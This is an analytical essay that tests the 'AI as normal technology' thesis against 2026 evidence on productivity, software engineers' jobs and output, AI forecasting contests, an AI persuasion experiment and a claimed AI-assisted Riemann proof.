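These answers may be consistent with the workers'. In a firm with 50 employees, a 2% time saving is equivalent to one extra employee, and a large order or a bad winter can easily change sales per employee by more than that. An executive could therefore miss the effect, or employees could keep the saved time for themselves. The survey ended in January 2026, before the year's stronger models were released. It is good evidence that AI had not transformed many firms by then, but only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

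The executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives predicted 2.25%. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 1% that Acemoglu's estimate implies for a whole decade. The executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so most of the gain would have to come from firms that already use it. Executives know their own firms, but they had seen almost no effect so far, and their optimism may partly come from publicity about AI.

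Studies of particular tasks find much larger effects. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship across the economy. Both findings can be true if those uses make up only a small share of all work.

### Why American productivity is growing faster

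US output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It grew 2.1% over the whole year. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because the government often revises the figure heavily. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. A later estimate, in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, was 1.8%.

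Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in early 2026 that the gains from AI had begun to appear. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thought firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the growth.

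Later revisions weakened his case. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives the current official figures for productivity growth as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed as more people used AI. Other influences could have hidden a contribution from AI, but if AI were the main cause of productivity growth, one would expect growth to rise as more people used it.

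The timing also suggests that AI did not start the faster growth. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates it from the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and when investment in AI was still small. He suggests that the wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic may have started it. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Neither argument rules out that AI has since begun to contribute to growth.

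International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco of where US productivity growth came from. Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one point faster than from 2005 to 2022. Investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5%, nearly twice as much as before, so they account for about 0.6 points of the acceleration. That leaves about 0.4 points for everything else, including any benefit from using AI.

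Estimates of TFP growth differ, partly because it is a remainder, so an error in measuring hours or equipment changes it directly. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* cites earlier research from the same bank that put underlying productivity gains close to zero. It adds that tighter immigration policy may have raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries such as farming. The economist Ilian Mihov calculates that TFP fell in 2026, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026).

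Comparing industries avoids some of these problems. If AI were raising productivity, productivity growth should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found such a relationship, but it was weak and could have been due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI use. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the agency that compiles the US national accounts, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

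Economists who estimate AI's contribution to productivity give small figures. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, out of productivity growth that he puts at roughly 14%. Realtid's *AI lyfter inte produktiviteten*, summarising an analysis by The Economist, gives a range of 0.25 to 0.5 points. Both estimates are well below the 2.2% that workers' reported time savings imply. If these estimates are right, most of the time AI saves has not yet become measurable output.

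Furman nevertheless expects AI to help lift productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. He thinks perhaps one firm in ten has learned to use AI well, while most have not adopted it on a large scale and some have become less productive because they are paying staff to experiment. Like Narayanan, he expects gains to continue even if the models stop improving.

The small effect so far is consistent with AI paying off as quickly as computers did. Productivity grew by 3.3% a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, faster than today, but the PC had been on sale for well over a decade by then. AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC when Bick, Blandin and Deming compared them, and three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, its contribution to output is hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but people who expect an explosion later might have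 predicted the same.

### What spending on AI proves

AI companies' revenue is better evidence of use than their number of accounts, because customers who get nothing from a product eventually stop paying for it. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. This growth is strong evidence that at least some customers find AI useful.

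AI companies' revenue does not measure how much more their customers produce. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI, the AI company's sales and the law firm's costs both rise by $1 million. GDP generally counts only the value that each firm adds to what it buys from others, so the payment adds nothing to GDP unless the law firm produces more or cuts other costs. Some customers may also be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

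OpenAI's revenue is still small compared with the US economy. Even if all of the $35 billion expected for 2026 came from American customers, it would be only about 0.1% of the $31 trillion economy. Revenue could triple for another year or two, and economists would still learn little from it about productivity in the firms that pay for AI.

Spending on data centres is much larger, but it reflects how much companies expect people to use AI in future. Its effect on growth is also uncertain. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates that AI investment was responsible for 92%, 39% or almost none of American growth in 2025. Much of the disagreement is about imports, which do not count towards GDP. About three quarters of the cost of a data centre goes on computer equipment. If a company spends $1 billion on one and imports all the equipment,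 the project directly adds only about $250 million to American GDP.

Investors have reacted strongly to AI news even though, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), data on output and jobs show limited signs of a broad transformation. Share prices reflect profits that investors expect many years from now, so they can rise long before productivity does, but they can also rise because those expectations are wrong.

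## What happened to software engineers and other exposed workers

AI agents now write most of the code at some companies, yet the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing in mid-2026. It was probably growing more slowly than it would have without AI, and young workers in the most exposed jobs had fared worst. Software is the hardest test of the normal technology thesis, because AI is most capable there, programmers adopted it early, and few rules restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI doesn't replace software engineers, most other professions should be even safer.

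### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work, and much other office work, into three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it. Suppose a bank wants customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones. Someone has to decide whether a freeze also blocks the customer's rent payment. An AI agent can then write the code in minutes. Before the release, someone has to check that the freeze blocks every payment it should, and take responsibility if it doesn't.

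Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has already compressed most of the middle layer and that better models alone will not remove the other two layers. Both depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers, which engineers need time to build.

Part of their evidence is a 2019 paper that summarised earlier studies, in which coding took from 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a developer who codes 9% of the time could do 10% more work, while one who codes 61% of the time could do 2.6 times as much. The claim that writing code was never the bottleneck fits the first developer much better than the second.

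The history of the occupation supports their argument. American statisticians count programmers, who mainly turn instructions into code, separately from software developers, who have a wider role. DeLong reports in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had about 500,000 programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000, alongside 2.25 million developers. Programming tools improved enormously over those thirty years, and the number of developers grew while the number of programmers fell. But the earlier tools could not suggest what to build or look for mistakes in a colleague's work, so the precedent is weaker for those tasks than for writing code.

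### What New York's layoff filings show

Several companies have said that AI let them cut staff. Block, which makes Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Narayanan and Kapoor found similar circumstances behind every layoff of software engineers attributed to AI that they examined. In one survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

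New York's layoff notices offer a check on such claims. Since March 2025, the state has required companies giving notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether "technological innovation or automation" was a cause. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year, and none cited this cause, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). By late May, one company had cited it, the coffee maker Nespresso. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that Nespresso's disclosure covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%.

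The true share could be higher, because a company that wants investors to believe AI is saving it money may still see no advantage in telling the state. A bigger problem is that the filings record only dismissals. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI reduces employment mostly through slower hiring, because firing people is expensive and loses knowledge the company needs. An employer that stops replacing people who leave doesn't have to file a notice. The filings are therefore fairly good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but not against a slowdown in hiring caused by AI.

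Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives. In it, 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, and 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap shows that executives believe the hype. That seems right, but the people who lost those jobs still lost them because of AI. If the executives were wrong, we should expect many of their companies to rehire.

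### Much more code, slightly more software

If deciding and delivering limit output, AI should increase the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's output after adopting an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

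| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In one study, commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it for an eightfold increase in code and 30% more releases, but those figures come from different sets of tools. The eightfold increase came from agents that work alongside a developer, which raised releases by only 20%, so the correct figures make their point slightly stronger.

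Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If AI made one stage's output unlimited and human effort stayed the same, the gain at the next stage would follow the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, with θ in place of the automated share. θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1% more from the stage before. Demirer and his co-authors estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. At that elasticity, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% if θ is 0.5, and would only slightly more than double it even if θ is 0.9.

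Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. The team checked for this by examining earlier trends and running the same comparison on coding tools without AI, so the timing of adoption probably doesn't explain results this large. Counting releases is a crude measure, though, because one release can contain a small correction or a year's work.

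Demand may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Most of them gained new apps faster after mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The data leave out software that businesses write for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of software has much more room for growth because it doesn't compete for the public's spare time.

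### The company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

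That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues also compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate from this comparison was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on learning. Two other methods gave average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically strong. He and colleagues think using these methods attributes too much of AI's effect to the general rise in output in early 2026.

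The gain was 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could have been due to chance. The firm's bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Few firms let engineers spend so freely on AI, and many depend on old code, so he and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

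They found that the extra pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. But a pull request is an intermediate product. In the GitHub study, pull requests rose 2.5-fold while releases rose by 30%, so the company could have doubled its pull requests without coming close to doubling what its customers received.

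### Why developers' own estimates are unreliable

The most rigorous study tested tools that are now out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

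The random assignment makes this strong evidence about AI's effect on those developers in early 2025, but the result can't be extended to the agents of late 2026, to beginners or to new projects. The gap it found between what people believed and what happened remains important because it is a reason to distrust many later reports of huge gains.

METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably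 larger.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite its median estimates, in which respondents reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median respondent also reported working three times as fast. METR (2026) warns that speedups can exceed gains in value, as when a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than she could by hand, but would never have built it without AI because it adds little to the project. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates of the time saved by using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

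Estimates of time saved also vary widely between people. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long tasks would have taken seven METR staff without Claude Code. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but these apply only to tasks on which they used Claude Code. A programmer who does a tenth of her work 13 times faster finishes all her work only about 9% sooner.

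### Fewer openings for the young

Productivity studies don't show whether employers need fewer people. Economists at the Federal Reserve, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, estimated that employment in coding jobs was still growing after ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have grown without AI. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9% fewer jobs. The estimate excludes the self-employed, so part of the shortfall may be workers who started their own businesses. It also depends on how well the economists could predict hiring without AI, which is difficult in an industry that had just come through a pandemic boom.

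Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a healthy picture. It is evidence against mass replacement, but a 9% shortfall would be a substantial loss and fits poorly with their suggestion that cheaper software might increase demand for engineers.

The "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen uses payroll records to compare employment across ages and occupations. Its August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The figure is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment grew by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed group.

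Payroll data can show that a gap opened and for whom, but not why. Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer and often from home, where beginners can't easily learn from colleagues. Employers might therefore prefer experienced staff for these jobs regardless of what AI can do. Researchers could help separate the two causes by comparing jobs that people can do remotely but AI can't do well with jobs that AI can do well but people must do in person. If remote work were responsible, young workers should be losing ground in the first group too.

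Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark covers software and other exposed occupations. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, and their 2025 paper found almost no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than 1%. The study is better evidence about people who already had jobs than about those who couldn't get hired, and it predates the coding agents that changed software work. The Danish and American findings could therefore both be right, if AI has little effect on most existing workers but makes it harder for new ones to get hired.

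### Could AI decide and deliver too?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more and more decisions. They argue that once anyone can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

This is a good reason to expect that some people will always be deciding things, but it doesn't show how many. A company with 100 engineers might need only 20 for the harder decisions. Whether the other 80 find work depends on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper. If prices fall in line with the labour that software requires, then

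number of engineers is multiplied by g^(ε − 1)

Here g is how many times as much each engineer produces as before, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which is above 1 if a 1% fall in price raises the amount sold by more than 1%. Suppose engineers become 1.5 times as productive. If ε is 1.5, the industry needs 22% more of them, and if ε is 0.5, the industry needs 18% fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is very elastic, because the number of programmers grew from almost none in 1950 to millions. But computers also became vastly cheaper and more common over that period, so the growth doesn't show how much of the effect came from cheaper programming.

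The programmer Simon Willison largely agrees with the essay, but reports that AI already helps him with deciding and verifying. Willison (2026) thinks his remaining value lies in how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. That understanding may be hard to keep. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, describes an engineer who went back to writing most of his code by hand after features built with Claude Code twice crashed his company's product. In reply, one reader described fixing a difficult bug with AI, reviewing the code for days, and then barely being able to explain it to a manager. These are anecdotes, and other readers, mostly working on new projects, reported no such trouble. Still, the two accounts suggest that people can lose the understanding that the outer layers require even while they remain formally in charge.

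The strongest evidence that AI can do work in the delivery layer comes from the company that doubled its pull requests. The number of pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers, and the company had AI do much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that engineers later had to undo, although this measure would miss slow damage such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

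Evidence from open-source projects on how often people review AI-assisted code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the heaviest automation, the review rate was already only about 50% before agents arrived, and it then fell below 30%.

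Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person is still accountable for code that nobody has read. But accountability creates jobs mainly if it makes companies pay people to check the work. They say societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms, even if the technical barriers disappear. No law requires a human reviewer for most software, so accountability protects jobs least in the industry they use as their test, and would protect them much more in medicine.

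The port of Bun is also evidence against the essay's view. Bun, which Anthropic acquired in 2025, is a program for running JavaScript code. AI agents helped move it to a different programming language, Rust, in 11 days, while a team rewriting a large program by hand might need many months. A port is an unusually favourable case, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do, and its tests can show whether the new one does it. Earlier human work had supplied most of the deciding and much of the checking. The bank with the card-freezing feature would start with neither an old program nor its tests. But companies have a lot of old software to replace, and for that work the outer layers of deciding and checking may take much less effort than the essay suggests.

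In Demirer and colleagues' model, an AI improvement at a later stage of production raises final output more than the same improvement at an earlier stage, because fewer human bottlenecks follow it. A modest improvement in automated testing or release management could therefore matter more than another tenfold increase in code. This makes AI's effect on delivery more important to track than the amount of code it writes.

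### What would count against the argument by late 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will keep making the important decisions is hard to refute as stated, because any decision that AI takes over can be reclassified as unimportant. Employment and output are better tests. If the number of experienced engineers fell for two years while businesses used more and more software, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI can't replace them. A fall that coincided with a recession or a collapse in AI funding would be much weaker evidence.

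If people remain the bottleneck, releases should also keep lagging far behind code. AI would seem to have got through the outer layers if a repeat of the GitHub study found that releases had risen three- or fourfold with teams no larger than before, or if established companies shipped payment systems or hospital software without human review and had no more failures than their competitors.

A lasting shortage of jobs for beginners is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual careers to be unstable even if total demand holds up, so the 19% gap doesn't contradict them. It would contradict them if the gap reached older workers, so that employers who hired few 23-year-olds in 2025 also hired few 28-year-olds in 2028, including people with several years' experience of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it.

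## Whether AI is staying within human range

By December 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as expert human forecasters, and in text conversations, chatbots were changing more minds than champion debaters could. An AI model had also almost certainly helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only just. Their prediction about persuasion is still largely untested, though the best study undermines the reasoning behind it.

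### Tools and the savanna

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far surpass people, as it does at chess, partly because they see human ability as a product of tools and training as well as biology. For example, people can predict elections fairly well because they have polls, statistics and computers, and better AI adds to those tools.

In the AI 2027 team's reply, Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought people close to any ceiling on ability. Our ancestors on the African savanna gained nothing from scoring well in forecasting contests, so he saw no reason to think that people forecast as well as is possible. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that this objection assumes the biological view of ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They are not suggesting that a savanna-dweller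 who travelled to the present could predict elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is fair but doesn't fully meet the objection, because tools extend what people can do without removing every human limit. A forecaster with access to every database can still read only a few hundred words a minute. Whether such limits matter depends on the task, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument that expert forecasters have little room left to improve.

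### How much room there is above an expert

That argument is about irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that no amount of skill can remove. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the available information justifies a probability of q and a forecaster says p, then

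expected error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only part of a forecaster's error depends on skill. Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected squared error of 0.21. A person who says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.22, so even a perfect AI would do only slightly better.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better polls can lower the minimum possible error in election forecasts. Suppose a new poll divided candidates with a 70% chance of winning into two thirds with a 95% chance and one third with a 20% chance. The minimum error would fall from 0.21 to 0.085. But they think a trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the useful information from whatever data exists. They therefore see forecasting as unlike chess, where vast computation gives AI a decisive advantage.

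The weak point is the time it takes to collect the data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Speed matters in forecasting too if most forecasters run out of time before useful information.

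Narayanan and Kapoor use their argument to predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

### Forecasting: level, with caveats

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in under 150 hours. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

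The Cup falls outside the terms of the prediction because it didn't match AI against a trained team, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and many questions had little to do with geopolitics. Telling the Future describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to wins in stringent head-to-head contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events. But the institute had last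 collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, and cites research showing that teams outperform individuals. It also doubts that questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup resemble what governments want to know. Copying is another problem, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its points about teams and geopolitics are relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically concerns both.

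The closest test of the prediction is FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores. A lead of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
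| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

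All the entrants forecast events that had not yet happened, so information about the answers could not leak in. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on many earlier claims of parity because researchers tested AI on questions that had already resolved, which made such leaks possible. The FutureEval questions are short-term, however, so they provide little evidence about forecasts over several years.

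Some AI forecasters have also made money. In July, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a startup founder had told him his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, a prediction market. A return like that requires very large risks as well as good forecasts, and people who took the same risks and lost are less likely to talk about it.

The forecasting prediction stands for now, because AI has matched trained humans but not meaningfully outperformed them. We would expect a tie if both teams were close to the irreducible error, but we would equally expect one if AI were just passing humans as it improved. Several more seasons of ties while the underlying models improve would support Narayanan and Kapoor, whereas a lead for the bots as large as the professionals had in 2025 would refute them.

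People may keep an advantage for longer on harder kinds of forecasting question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Persuasion: outside the prediction, but awkward for it

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

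AI moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions of practising against the AI and studying its methods, and still lost to it by 4.1 points.

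In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p. The increase from AI was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the two effects is more reliable.

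None of this directly tests the prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action, and it need not be against one's interest. Giving to charity is an action and costs the donor money, but most people wouldn't say that giving 21p to a cause they support harms them. A proper test might involve persuading people to put their savings into a bad investment, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it.

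The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast with chess assumes that speed gives AI no decisive advantage at tasks like this one, but speed seems to have been the AI's main advantage here. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than how many of them were true.

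The experiment also put the humans at a disadvantage, because the platform did not let them paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with prepared answers, or with an AI model to write them, might have done as well as the AI. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human ability includes tools, provided the canvasser added something of her own.

Most of AI's effect had worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the participants who returned, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Lasting influence may therefore require repeated conversations, which nobody has yet tested in this way.

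### Mathematics has no irreducible error

Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict an election, so expert forecasters are already close to the best possible performance. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on chance, so no similar limit keeps expert mathematicians close to the best possible performance in their field. We should therefore expect AI to be able to surpass human experts by more in mathematics than in forecasting.

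On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that a day later, two organisations that specialise in such proofs said they had reviewed the code and were confident it was correct. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain".

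Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that people must still check that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so formal recognition is a long way off. Even so, the proof is very probably sound.

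It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A similar question applies to OpenAI's claim in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, with the help of 10,000 agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that OpenAI had used the same route he and Alpöge had been following, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In both cases, human specialists seem to have at least partly directed the work.

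Even so, AI now appears to be better than most mathematicians at finding long and difficult proofs. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as one of the few exceptions they allow, like chess, since a computer can check each step and speed clearly helps. But the same is true of much programming, so the exceptions may not be few.

Finding a proof is also only part of a mathematician's job. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked the Riemann proof on his own computer, said mathematicians will need years to understand how to apply it (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

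### Which kind of "human range" survives

The claim that AI is staying within human range is getting weaker, if it means that AI is no better than experts at most tasks. AI is better than experts at persuading people through text, and probably at finding proofs. But these are only two tasks, and AI still failed badly in mid-2026 when Kirgis and colleagues gave it open-ended research questions.

The idea that AI cannot beat people who use AI is harder to judge, because none of these contests tested it directly. Skilled forecasters already use AI for research, and some of them still finish above every bot, so they may be adding something that AI lacks on its own. Judging by chess, that advantage could be temporary. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a good player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from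 human help.

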